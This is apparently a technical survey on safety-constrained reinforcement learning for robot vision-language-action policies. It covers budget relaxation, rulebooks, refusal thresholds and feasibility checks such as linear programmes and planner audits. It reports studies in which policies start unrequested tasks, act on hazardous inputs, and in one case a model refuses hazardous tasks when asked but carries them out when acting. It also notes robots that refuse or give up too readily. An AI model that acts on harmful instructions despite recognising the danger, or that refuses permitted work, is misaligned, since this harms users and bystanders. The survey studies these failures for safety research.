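Each set on the left lies inside the one to its right, so a state where one policy fails may still belong to the set on the right. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* describes how research has shifted from the left-hand safety set to the right-hand one, and names finding the largest set as the main difficulty.

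Even for a single policy, a few trials may not show whether safe completion is feasible. If all four simulated continuations of an action fail, the policy's true chance of safe completion could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level.

ShieldVLA mixes the two columns. Its equations use the best next action, which corresponds to the safe set. The critic learns this way on the two Safety-CHORES tasks, where the robot chooses among 20 actions. For the car, the TurtleBot and the Franka arm, whose actions are continuous, the critic assumes that the current policy will choose the next action. A negative value there means that the current policy is heading for a violation, although a better policy might avoid it. This suits the recovery updates, which can help only if a safer action exists, but those negative values do not show where safety is impossible.

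## What to do when the task and the budget really conflict

Once an engineer has shown that no policy can reach the cup without touching the glasses, more training can't help, and someone has to decide what to give up. Researchers have proposed four options, in which the robot keeps to the limit and fails, loosens the limit and takes a penalty, breaks the least important rule, or hands the task to a person. In the cup example with a budget of 0.5, the robot's own success rate ranges from 70% to 100% depending on the option, and the share of kitchens where it pushes through glasses ranges from 0% to 30%.

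### Hold the limit and accept failure

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a robot should never cross its safety limit, because a collision can injure someone or damage property. They object that methods such as SafeVLA treat safety as a soft objective. Training penalizes collisions, but nothing stops the robot from colliding in a scene unlike those in its training. They therefore leave the policy as it is and add a filter, AEGIS, which corrects each action before the arm carries it out.

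1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. Depth cameras locate that object. The filter encloses it in an ellipsoid, encloses the gripper in another, and computes the distance h between the two.
3. The filter replaces the policy's action with the closest action that doesn't shrink the distance too fast:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge -10\,h.$$

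The gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 10 cm from the obstacle, but only at 10 cm/s when it is 1 cm away. The allowed speed falls with the distance, so the distance never reaches zero. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the vision model picks the right object and each ellipsoid encloses what it represents. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the arm.

In a blocked kitchen, such a filter would stop the gripper just short of the glasses or let it slide sideways until time ran out. If the filter worked perfectly, the robot would succeed in 70% of kitchens and touch no glasses. In simulated tests, Hu and colleagues' filter raised average success because many collisions had been making the task fail. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

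This answer causes some avoidable failures because the filter checks only the next moment and can't distinguish a kitchen with no safe route from one where the policy is simply heading the wrong way. It also treats every failure as acceptable. There is a convincing case for this with cups, because people usually notice a missing cup and can fetch it themselves, whereas nobody can undo an injury. The same argument is much less convincing for medicine.

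### Relax the budget at a price

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) note in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that engineers often don't know in advance which limits a robot can meet. Their method chooses the limit and the policy together during training, and penalizes every departure from the original limit.

Let u be the amount added to the budget and f(u) the price of adding it. The price starts at zero and rises faster as u grows. For a cost budget, the problem becomes

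$$\max_{\pi,\,u}\; J_R(\pi)-f(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b+u.$$

Write V(b) for the best success rate within a budget of b. For any given u, the best policy achieves V(b + u), so what remains is to maximise V(b + u) − f(u). At the maximum the two slopes are equal:

$$V'(b+u)=f'(u).$$

The slope on the left is the extra success that one more unit of budget would allow, which is the Lagrange multiplier λ of the relaxed problem. The relaxation therefore stops where the marginal penalty for relaxing the budget equals λ. There is only one such point because each further unit of relaxation adds a larger penalty than the last, while the extra success it allows stays the same or shrinks. Ding and colleagues call this point the resilient equilibrium.

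In the cup example, success is V(b) = 0.7 + b/5 up to a budget of 1.5, so the multiplier is 0.2. How far to raise the budget depends on the penalty chosen for raising it. If raising it by u carries a penalty of 0.2u², the marginal penalty is 0.4u, which equals the multiplier at u = 0.5. The budget then rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and success rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Price of relaxing by u | Relaxation | New budget | Success |
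|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.2u² | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1u² | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

Training adds one step to the usual Lagrangian method, changing u in proportion to λ − f′(u) after each policy update. The update of λ uses the relaxed budget b + u instead of b. At the equilibrium, u and λ stop changing.

The method also works when the original budget is infeasible. In the kitchens with the cabinet, for example, the minimum cost is 1 but the budget is 0.5. With a penalty of 0.2u² for raising the budget by u, the budget rises to 1.0, the multiplier settles at 0.2, and the robot fetches every cup in the clear kitchens. Slater's condition has to hold only for some relaxed budget.

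Ding and colleagues tested this on small simulated worlds. In one, a robot had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third. They deliberately set minimum times that it couldn't meet. With relaxation, the robot divided its time among all three areas, whereas under the same algorithm without relaxation it never monitored the third. These worlds are far simpler than a kitchen that a robot sees through a camera, so the tests are weak evidence about VLA policies.

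A critic can say that relaxing the budget only moves the arbitrary choice from the budget to the penalty for exceeding it. If that penalty is linear, the method is the same as charging a fixed penalty for each unit of cost above the budget. In the cup example, the relaxation also raises the share of kitchens where the robot pushes through glasses from 10% to 20%. If someone chose a budget of 0.5 because it was the most damage they would accept, the relaxation allows more than that.

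The best reply is that an engineer can choose how heavily to penalize loosening each limit. Penalizing it very steeply keeps a torque limit almost fixed, while penalizing it gently lets a limit on scuffed skirting boards move. The final value of u also shows the owner how far training departed from the original budget, which a fixed penalty doesn't.

### Rank the rules and break the least important

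A self-driving car that finds a parked van in its lane should cross the line and drive around it. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues point out in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) that planning methods of the time reported failure when no route obeyed every rule. A *minimum-violation* planner instead looks for the route that breaks the rules least, taking their importance into account.

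Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed this idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it. The score for a 45 km/h speed limit might be the time the car spends above it. For collisions with people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies.

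In the simplest example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line.

| Trajectory | Collision (first) | Crosses double line (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve | 0 | 1 |

The planner compares the first column and consults the second only to break a tie, so the car swerves. Censi and colleagues use "no concept of infeasibility" because a car may face only bad outcomes and must still choose the least bad one.

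Another way to rank rules is to give each one a reward and maximise the total for the rules that the robot obeys, as Tůmová and colleagues do. Two minor rules worth 3 each then outweigh a major one worth 5. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, prevent this by sorting rules into classes and comparing the classes strictly in order of priority. Within a class, they multiply the time that the car spends breaking each rule by the rule's weight, and add the results. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also combines a hierarchy with weights, because in general no system can guarantee all its rules under all conditions.

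What the robot should do still depends on how the task ranks against the safety rules. Reyes Castro and colleagues require the car to reach its destination, and minimise violations only among the routes that get there. In the cup example, their planner would fetch every cup, at an average cost of 1.5. Censi and colleagues' illustrative rulebook for a self-driving taxi puts human safety at the top and progress towards the destination near the bottom. A household robot that ranked protecting glasses above fetching cups would not fetch any cups from the blocked kitchens.

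Strict priority can also produce absurd results, because the size of a violation doesn't matter across ranks. If glasses rank above medicine, the robot will let a patient miss a dose rather than brush one glass for a single step. Censi and colleagues offer two ways to soften strict priority. A rule's score can ignore small departures, as when a clearance rule counts zero violation for any car that stays beyond a set distance. Rules of equal rank can also be combined in a weighted sum, so an engineer could rank glasses and medicine equally and trade one against the other.

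In one of their experiments, the ranking of collisions determines which vehicle the car hits. The planner detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can brake at 3.5 m/s², so it needs about 12.9 metres to stop and will hit one of them. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits the vehicle at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed.

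Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't choose such priorities. They want national or global regulation to set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

Rankings are also harder to apply to VLA policies than to cars. A rulebook planner compares predicted trajectories, while a VLA policy goes directly from images to actions, so it would need a simulator or a learned video model to predict the outcomes of those actions.

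### Decline, stop or ask a person

The fourth answer requires the robot to recognise that it shouldn't go ahead, and most current policies are bad at this. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained VLA models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every episode, and five of them completed a task nobody had asked for in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Two of the models were also told to do impossible things with objects in the scene, and they completed an unrequested task in 61% to 73% of those episodes. Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, which pair every instruction with a demonstration of movement.

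They tried three remedies:

- *A sentence in the instruction* telling the robot not to move if it has no task. None of the six models held still.
- *A gate* that compares the model's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and holds the arm if they nearly match. It stopped five of the six models when the instruction contained no task. An impossible instruction can still change the planned movements, and then the gate lets the robot start.
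- *Further training* in which 15% of the instructions contained no task and the correct response was to hold still. The retrained models no longer completed tasks when nobody had given them one, but they still started on impossible instructions.

Policies do no better with hazards. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested policies on hazardous inputs, such as those involving a person's hand or a fire risk, and ten model families produced an unsafe action every time. However, the strictest version of the test counts almost any movement as unsafe, presumably even backing away, so the result shows that the policies don't hold still, not that they always do harm.

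Many robots use a larger model to plan and a smaller policy to move. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested such planners on 6,069 instructions that should not be carried out as stated. Some were physically impossible, and others contradicted themselves, like "Give me the red wooden block without touching it". (*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) covers *premise conflicts*, which are similar clashes between an instruction and the scene.) The best model declined 39% of the 6,069 instructions, and Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 16.5%. Better prompting raised Gemini's rate to 93.6%. But a planner that refused everything would score 100% on these instructions, so interpreting Gemini's score also requires knowing how often it refuses ordinary requests.

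*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) did include ordinary requests. Grover had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm on three hazardous tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. The control program let the model give up if a goal could not be achieved. The model used this option in the 11 failed trials, always because it had trouble moving the object and never because of the danger. When Grover showed the same model the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined in all 15 hazardous cases and in none of the 15 harmless ones.

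With 15 trials, the true rates could differ from the measured rates by as much as 20 percentage points, and asking directly makes a safety judgement more likely. However, the contrast is too large to be chance, and it suggests that a robot may recognise a danger but still follow the instruction because its control loop has no step for checking whether the action is safe.

A robot that can decline a task may do so too often. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies navigation robots searching for an object that may not be there, and reports that simply adding a "not found" action can make a robot give up before it has searched properly. A refusal can also hide an avoidable failure, since the task may be possible in that kitchen but beyond the robot's own policy. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) also cites a user study which found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses.

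Derner's reply is to put a number on each mistake. In his scheme, carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking costs 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. Suppose the robot thinks the instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe. Its expected losses are

- execute: 20(1 − p),
- ask: p + 2(1 − p),
- refuse: 4p.

The robot should therefore execute if p is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuse if it is below 2/5, and ask in between. If the penalty for refusing a clear instruction is 8 instead of 4, the lower threshold drops to 2/9, and the robot asks in many cases where it would have refused.

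In tests on written instructions, his system executed none of 142 unsafe ones, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Its average loss on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods. But the system needs good probabilities. In two of six model configurations, a version that relied only on ten sampled answers from the model never executed a clear instruction.

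Derner sorts instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. "Fetch the cup" in a blocked kitchen fits none of these categories well, because the instruction is clear and the robot can carry it out, but only by pushing through the glasses. The natural response is to explain the problem and ask the user how to proceed. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), for example, a robot told to lift an overloaded crate refuses but offers to bring a dolly. *RationalVLA* (2025) gives a VLA policy a special output for rejecting defective instructions, which could be used to trigger such a response.

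If a person takes over in every blocked kitchen, all the cups arrive and the robot touches no glasses. Under the other three answers, the robot does the task alone and can't achieve both. But someone has to be available to take over, and there will be 30 interruptions in every 100 tasks.

### What the disagreement is about

The four answers treat the budget b differently. It can be a real limit on harm, such as the torque at which a joint breaks, in which case relaxing it gains nothing. But sometimes b is a tuning choice, like SafeVLA's budget of 20% of another policy's cost, and it would be hard to justify leaving a patient without medicine to stay within it.

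Researchers also disagree about who may change the limit. With AEGIS, nobody changes it while the robot is working. In Ding and colleagues' method, the training algorithm changes it, subject to a penalty that the designer set. Censi and colleagues leave the most serious priorities to public regulation, and Derner lets the operator set the losses and the person giving the instruction answer the robot's question. Who should decide probably depends on who bears the harm. The owner of the glasses can accept a risk to them but can't accept one on behalf of a visitor, so neither the owner nor the training algorithm should be able to change limits that protect other people.

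Failing the task can itself be harmful. Suppose a care robot is fetching medicine, and a missed dose does as much harm as k steps of contact. In a blocked kitchen, going ahead causes a harm of 5 and giving up causes a harm of k, so the minimum cost over all kitchens is 0.3 times the smaller of the two. If k = 2, the minimum is 0.6, and the least harmful policy still gives up in blocked kitchens. If k = 20, the minimum is 1.5, and the least harmful policy always goes ahead.

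Once a missed dose counts as a cost, a budget of 0.5 is infeasible either way. The multiplier then keeps rising, which at least alerts the engineer to a conflict that otherwise looked healthy in training. Counting the missed dose also shows that keeping to the contact limit isn't the cautious choice when a missed dose is worse than broken glasses.

### How an expected budget makes the choice unnoticed

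An engineer who trains a robot under an expected budget has already chosen among these answers, usually without meaning to. The optimiser allocates the budget to the scenes where it adds the most success per unit of cost, and leaves the task uncompleted in the rest.

Suppose half the blocked kitchens have a few glasses in the way and half have many, with the same average cost as before. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy is as follows.

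| Kitchen | Share of all kitchens | Cost of going ahead | Robot goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 0 | always |
| A few glasses | 15% | 2 | always |
| Many glasses | 15% | 8 | one time in six |

The success rate is 87.5%, and all the failures are in the most cluttered kitchens. If those kitchens belong to frail people who need their medicine, the robot usually fails the people who depend on it most. Every delivery earns the same reward, so the optimiser can't take this into account. It would spend the budget on those kitchens first only if delivering medicine earned more than four times as much as any other delivery. Even then, the budget would cover only 6.25 of the 15 most cluttered kitchens in every 100, and the robot would give up in all the kitchens with a few glasses.

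The resulting policy mixes the first and third answers. Sometimes the robot gives up, which keeps it within the limit but leaves the task undone. Otherwise it completes the task with the least possible damage, as Reyes Castro and colleagues' planner would, even if that incurs a cost of 8 in a single kitchen. It never asks anyone, because asking earns no reward.

Rewarding the robot for handing over would help only partly. If a handover earned 0.9 and a delivery 1, the robot would hand over in the 12.5% of kitchens where it used to give up. But it would still push through glasses in 17.5% of kitchens to gain the extra 0.1, because the optimiser uses any budget that raises the reward. To stop this, the engineer would have to reward a handover as highly as a delivery, or cut the budget to zero.

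## Checking feasibility before training

Some people blame training for most conflicts, while others suspect the budget. They could settle many of their disputes if they knew, before training, whether the task can be done safely. Proving that it can is much easier than proving that it can't. One example of safe success settles the question for its scene, however it was produced. Proving that no safe solution exists means ruling out every possible policy. This requires a lower bound, a cost that provably no policy can get below, and no number of failed attempts can establish one.

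| Check | What it needs | If it finds a solution | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | a complete model with a manageable number of states | proof, within the model | proof, within the model |
| Synthesis from a formal specification | a logical specification and a model of the surroundings | proof, within the model | proof, within the model |
| Training on cost alone | a simulator and a training run | some policy meets the budget, perhaps by standing still | undecided |
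| Training with a required success rate | a simulator and usually several runs | some policy succeeds within the budget | undecided |
| Planner or human operator | full simulator information, or a person's time | a witness for that scene | undecided |

### Minimising cost in a known model

If the robot's world is small and its probabilities are known, a computer can prove either answer. Let x(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the robot takes action a in state s, and ρ(s) the probability that an episode starts in s. Each state includes the time step, so every episode ends. The minimum cost is the solution of

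$$\min_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s',a)=\rho(s')+\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Under this condition, the robot acts in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. The objective and constraints are linear in x, so this is a linear programme. To find the minimum cost of success at rate p, the engineer adds another linear condition, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ p, where r is 1 on the step that completes the task and 0 otherwise.

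Suppose a robot starts against a cabinet, with glasses between it and the cup, and has two possible actions. Backing away has a cost of 1 and never gets the cup. Going ahead has a cost of 5 and gets the cup 80% of the time. If the robot goes ahead in a fraction x of episodes, its expected cost is 1 + 4x and its success rate is 0.8x.

- Minimising cost alone gives x = 0 and a minimum cost of 1, so a budget of 0.5 is infeasible.
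- Minimising cost at a success rate of 60% gives x = 0.75 and a cost of 4. A budget of 3 can be met, but it allows a success rate of only 40%.

Anyone can check these answers without repeating the optimisation, because the programme also produces a *dual certificate*. Here the certificate is the inequality

$$\text{cost}\ \ge\ 1+5\times\text{success rate}.$$

The inequality cost ≥ 1 + 5 × success rate holds for both actions. Backing away gives 1 ≥ 1, and going ahead gives 5 ≥ 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5. Every policy is a mixture of these two actions, so the inequality holds for every policy, and a policy that succeeds 60% of the time has a cost of at least 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.

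In a larger world, the certificate consists of a number V(s) for each state and a price μ ≥ 0 on success, such that for every state and action

$$V(s)\ \le\ c(s,a)-\mu\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

with V equal to zero once the episode is over. Adding up these inequalities along an episode shows that any policy's expected cost is at least the average of V over the starting states plus μ times its success rate. The numbers don't have to be the best possible. Any V and μ that pass the test everywhere give a valid bound, and even a weak bound may be enough to rule out a budget. But if the inequality fails for a single state and action, the proof fails with it.

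Xiao, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing*, use the same kind of bound to allocate Alipay's coupons among customers. They also prove that the cost of the best policy never rises as the Lagrange multiplier rises. One can therefore search for the right multiplier by repeatedly halving the range, which narrows a range of 1 to about 0.001 in ten rounds. A robot engineer could use the same search but not the certificate, because the bound requires the most that *any* policy could achieve at a given multiplier, and a trained network shows only what one policy achieved.

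The size of the problem is the other obstacle. The grid world that *Operator Splitting* solves has 625 cells. An arm with seven joints, each divided into 20 angles, has 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, positions, and including the position of an object such as a glass would multiply that number.

A simplified model gives a valid lower bound on cost if the simplified robot can do everything the real one can at no greater cost. Suppose the only way to the cup is a 6 cm gap between glasses, and the gripper is 8 cm across at its narrowest. Even a gripper floating free of its arm couldn't get through without touching a glass, so the real one can't either. A model that restricts the robot, for instance by limiting the arm to a few preset movements, can show that a task is feasible but can't prove that it is infeasible.

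### Where the calculation becomes hard

The linear programme is quick because it limits only averages and lets the robot choose at random. Without random choices, the minimum cost is still easy to find when there is only one kind of cost. The computer works backwards from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the least cost from there on. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* extends this to minimising cost at a required level of reward. It adds to each state the amount of reward that the robot still has to deliver, which turns the problem into ordinary cost minimisation with many more states. Finding the exact best policy without random choices is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But with one cost limit, the paper's algorithm gets as close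 to the best reward as the user likes, in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

With two limits, even finding a deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard, as McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a robot has to load dishes weighing 3, 3, 3 and 1 kg onto two trays that can each bear 5 kg. No split puts exactly 5 kg on each tray, so the robot can't meet both limits. If the limits apply only to averages and the robot tosses a coin to choose a tray for each dish, each tray carries 5 kg on average and the plan is formally feasible, although one tray always ends up with at least 6 kg. Four dishes are easy to check by hand, but 50 dishes can be split in about 563 trillion ways.

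McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits that the running total of cost must never exceed in any possible outcome. Random choices no longer help, because each outcome has to stay within the limit by itself. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem is a special case. At each step, the robot packs an item or leaves it behind, and it must find the most valuable load that stays within the weight limit.

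With such limits, the robot also has to keep track of the cost it has already incurred, or it will act too cautiously or take too much risk. And the best achievable reward can jump when the limit changes slightly. For example, the four dishes can't be loaded at all if each tray can hold only 5.9 kg, but they can at 6 kg. The result of a check at one limit may therefore not hold at a limit just below it.

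This source of hardness probably matters less for robots than it seems, because it depends on costs with many digits. McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm adds the running total cost to the state, and it is fast if few different totals can occur. If a robot incurs a cost of either 0 or 1 at each step, a 600-step episode has at most 601 possible totals. Separate budgets for different types of cost are harder to handle because the algorithm has to track a total for each. Li and colleagues write SafeVLA's problem this way, although Zhang and colleagues' own equations add the types together. With five separate totals, there could be up to 601⁵ combinations, or about 78 trillion.

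An approximate method gives engineers most of what they need. McMahan and Zhu round the running totals so that there are fewer distinct values. The resulting policy earns at least the best reward possible within the limit, but may exceed the limit by up to a small amount ε that the user chooses. If the limit must not be exceeded, the engineer can lower it by ε before starting, at the risk of a lower reward. In their tests, the exact method took about a minute for a problem with 15 steps, while the approximation handled 100 steps in about 2 seconds with a permitted overrun of 10%.

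McMahan extends this to limits on averages, on the probability of exceeding a budget, and combinations of the two, as long as the number of limits is fixed. His algorithm either returns a policy that earns at least the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most ε, or correctly reports that no policy meets the limits.

If the algorithm answers "infeasible" for a budget b, that proves no policy can meet the budget. If it returns a policy, that proves only that a budget of b + ε can be met, unless the policy's own cost is at most b. Running the algorithm again with a budget of b − ε removes most of the doubt, because any policy it then returns has a cost of at most b. The question stays open only if the minimum cost is within ε of b. These checks work only when a computer can list every state of the world, or divide the world finely enough to list.

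### Specifications that no controller can meet

Some engineers describe a robot's task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay away from the stove" and "eventually deliver the cup". A synthesis program then tries to build a controller that meets all the requirements. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, point out that synthesis fails if and only if no controller achieves the specified behaviour, so a synthesis failure proves that the task is infeasible as specified, which a failed training run cannot do.

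Knowing which requirements are responsible is also useful. Earlier tools could only roughly identify the part of a specification that caused the failure. Raman and Kress-Gazit extract minimal explanations. For example, a robot might have to deliver a cup, never cross a wet floor, keep its motors quiet and return to its dock by ten. If the cup is in the kitchen and the kitchen floor is wet, a minimal explanation contains only the delivery and wet-floor requirements. Dropping either one resolves the conflict, but letting the robot make more noise does not.

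The proof is reliable only if the model is accurate. For example, a map that shows only rooms and doors leaves out any glasses in the robot's way, so synthesis can succeed on the map even when every real route to the cup breaks a glass.

Synthesis also usually requires a controller that is guaranteed to succeed. If the specification allows a door to stay shut forever, no controller can guarantee that the cup will be delivered, so synthesis fails even if the door is open 99 days out of 100. In a constrained Markov decision process, the same door would lower the success rate by about one percentage point. An engineer who uses synthesis to check a budget on average cost could therefore reject a feasible task.

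### Training runs as tests

When no usable model exists, an engineer can remove the task reward and train a policy only to keep its cost low. Apart from measurement error, that policy's cost is an upper bound on the minimum cost, so if the policy's cost is below the budget, the budget is feasible.

This test doesn't measure whether the robot can succeed at its task. In the two-action example, the robot would learn to back away at a cost of 1, and the run would never show that the cup costs 5. Where standing still has no cost, the engineer already knows the result, so the test is worth running only where doing nothing may cause harm.

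Choosing the action with the lowest immediate cost in every state can overestimate the minimum total cost a robot can achieve. Xiao and colleagues define the lowest-cost policy this way and assume that it stays strictly within the budget. Suppose a robot is standing in a narrow doorway as a person approaches. Staying put has no immediate cost, but the person then walks into the robot, at a cost of 3. Moving aside scrapes the door frame, at a cost of 1. The minimum total cost is therefore 1, but the policy that minimizes immediate cost stays put and incurs a cost of 3.

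The engineer can also test for success by making it a constraint. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) did this for video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to reach a goal in an arena while staying within limits on how often it did things such as entering lava or looking away from a marker.

With any one of five such limits, the agent learned to respect the limit and reach the goal. With all five at once, it respected every limit but failed the task entirely. This failure was avoidable, although it looked like a genuine conflict. When Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, training found a policy that met all the limits and also reached the goal.

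They explain that the agent had settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a limit. The success constraint gave it an incentive to pass through worse policies on the way to a better one. Training was faster still when the multiplier on success also scaled the ordinary reward, because the agent receives that reward for every step towards the goal.

Their results also show that failed runs are weak evidence of a conflict between the task and the safety limits. Before using constraints, they tried fixed penalties for three unwanted behaviours, with seven possible weights for each. None of the 343 combinations produced an agent that respected the three limits and did well at the task. The agent they later trained with constraints met five limits, which seem to include these three, so the demands were almost certainly compatible.

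A run with a required success rate can fail in the same way. Its multipliers may keep growing, as they do under an infeasible budget, unless the training method prevents it. In one experiment, Roy and colleagues required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and after 7.5 million steps replaced this with a limit it could meet. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the impossible limit grew throughout and performance collapsed. Roy and colleagues therefore rescaled the multipliers so that their sum never exceeds 1, which kept training stable. An engineer testing feasibility with this version should look for a multiplier that stays close to 1 while its limit remains broken.

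### Witnesses and an audit of 200 scenes

It often takes less work to look directly for witnesses, which are examples of the robot completing its task within the cost budget. A motion planner can search for a safe route using information that only the simulator has, such as the exact position of every object, or a person can steer the robot by remote control (teleoperation).

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two for a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A person marks a few key positions of the gripper relative to the target object, and a planner called CuRobo connects them with a collision-free path. This took 1.8 minutes of human effort per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for teleoperation. The marked positions can also be reused in new layouts, whereas each teleoperated run yields one demonstration. Cui and colleagues generated 500 candidate runs for each of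 40 tasks, and 19,664 of the 20,000 passed a human check.

Suppose an engineer draws 200 scenes at random from a benchmark and runs such a planner on each. The planner completes the task without a violation in 140, so those scenes are solvable. The other 60 might also be solvable, since the planner may have run out of time or the person may have marked a poor grasp. The highest possible rate of violation-free success on the 200 scenes is therefore between 70% and 100%.

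More work can narrow this range. Suppose a longer search solves 22 of the 60 scenes, and a human operator solves another 14. In 10 of the remaining scenes, a measurement like that of the 6 cm gap proves that no route exists, which leaves 14 scenes undecided.

| | Scenes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the first search | 140 | 70% |
| Solved by a longer search or by a person | 36 | 18% |
| Proved infeasible | 10 | 5% |
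| Undecided | 14 | 7% |

The best possible rate is now between 88% and 95%. If the engineer applies a figure to the whole benchmark, sampling error adds more uncertainty. For example, the first search solved 140 of the 200 scenes, so it might solve between about 64% and 76% of all scenes.

The audit so far corresponds to a limit of zero violations in every episode. To check a budget on average cost, the engineer should also let the planner break rules in the 60 unsolved scenes and record the lowest-cost successful route in each. Suppose these routes have an average cost of 5. A robot that followed the planner's routes in every scene would then always succeed on a budget of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If it went ahead in only a third of those 60 scenes, it would succeed 80% of the time on a budget of 0.5.

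These numbers are from the cup example, but 5 is now only the lowest cost the planner found. The true minimum cost of success may therefore be lower, and the best success rate at 0.5 may be higher than 80%.

A single good recording is also a weaker witness if the grasp sometimes slips, because the success may have been luck. If the engineer repeats the recorded behavior 20 times and it succeeds safely every time, the true rate of safe success is at least 86%, at the 95% confidence level.

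### What the planner knows and the camera doesn't

If a planner finds a safe trajectory, the robot is physically able to do the task safely, but the policy may lack the information to do so. Suppose the cup stands behind a tall box, and a glass is hidden on the left or the right of the box with equal probability. The planner reads the glass's position from the simulator and always reaches round the other side, so the audit finds every scene solvable. A policy that sees only the front of the box has to guess. Unless it can look behind the box first, it can reach the cup without touching the glass at most half the time.

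The planner must also use the same controls as the policy. If the simulator calculates the physics 120 times a second and the policy acts 15 times a second, a planner that acts at every physics step can react eight times as often.

In Cui and colleagues' hardest tasks for avoiding a person's hand, the hand holds an object that was not in the policy's training data. The planner succeeded in 87.0% of trials with no collisions. The VLA policy π0.5, the best of the eight tested, succeeded in 51.3% and collided in 10.0%. If both were tested on the same scenes, at least 87% of those scenes were solvable, and the other 13% may or may not have been.

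It isn't clear how much of the 35.7-point gap a camera policy could close. Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 on 500 demonstrations per task, and a version trained on 50 succeeded in 48.9% of trials. The extra demonstrations raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. But none of the demonstrations came from these hardest tasks, so the images may have contained enough information that the policy hadn't learned to use for new objects.

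Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The first gives the policy the exact positions of all objects to see whether it catches up with the planner. In the second, a person steers the robot while seeing only its camera images. If the person completes the task safely, the images contain enough information to do so, but if the person fails, the scene is again undecided, because a better policy might extract more from the same images.

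### Checks in published VLA studies

The clearest feasibility check in a VLA study comes from Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *SafeStage* benchmark has 97 simulated tasks. They kept a task only if it had at least one safe completion and their scoring didn't count every successful run as unsafe. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can that is supporting a bottle, and the safe solution is to put the bottle somewhere else first. In describing the check, they don't say whether a planner, a person or simple inspection supplied the safe completions. They also describe it only for whole tasks, but they test each task in three fixed scenes, and a task may be solvable in one scene but not another.

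Even so, the check makes their results much easier to interpret. The four policies they tested completed 33.74% of runs but only 9.84% safely, so about 71% of the successes involved a violation. The check suggests that some controller could have avoided most of these violations, though perhaps not these policies with their cameras. Without it, readers could suspect that many of the tasks left the robot no choice.

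Luo and colleagues also described the hazard in the instruction, for instance by telling the robot to move the bottle before the can. Safe success fell to 5.91%. The policies evidently couldn't use the extra information in that form, so a lack of information is unlikely to be their only problem.

Two other studies come close to such a check. Tayal and Nambi placed every target in their robot-arm environment so that a collision-free path to it exists, and Cui and colleagues reported the planner's success rate next to the policy's. Both approaches concern collision-free routes and don't establish whether a particular budget above zero can be met at a particular success rate.

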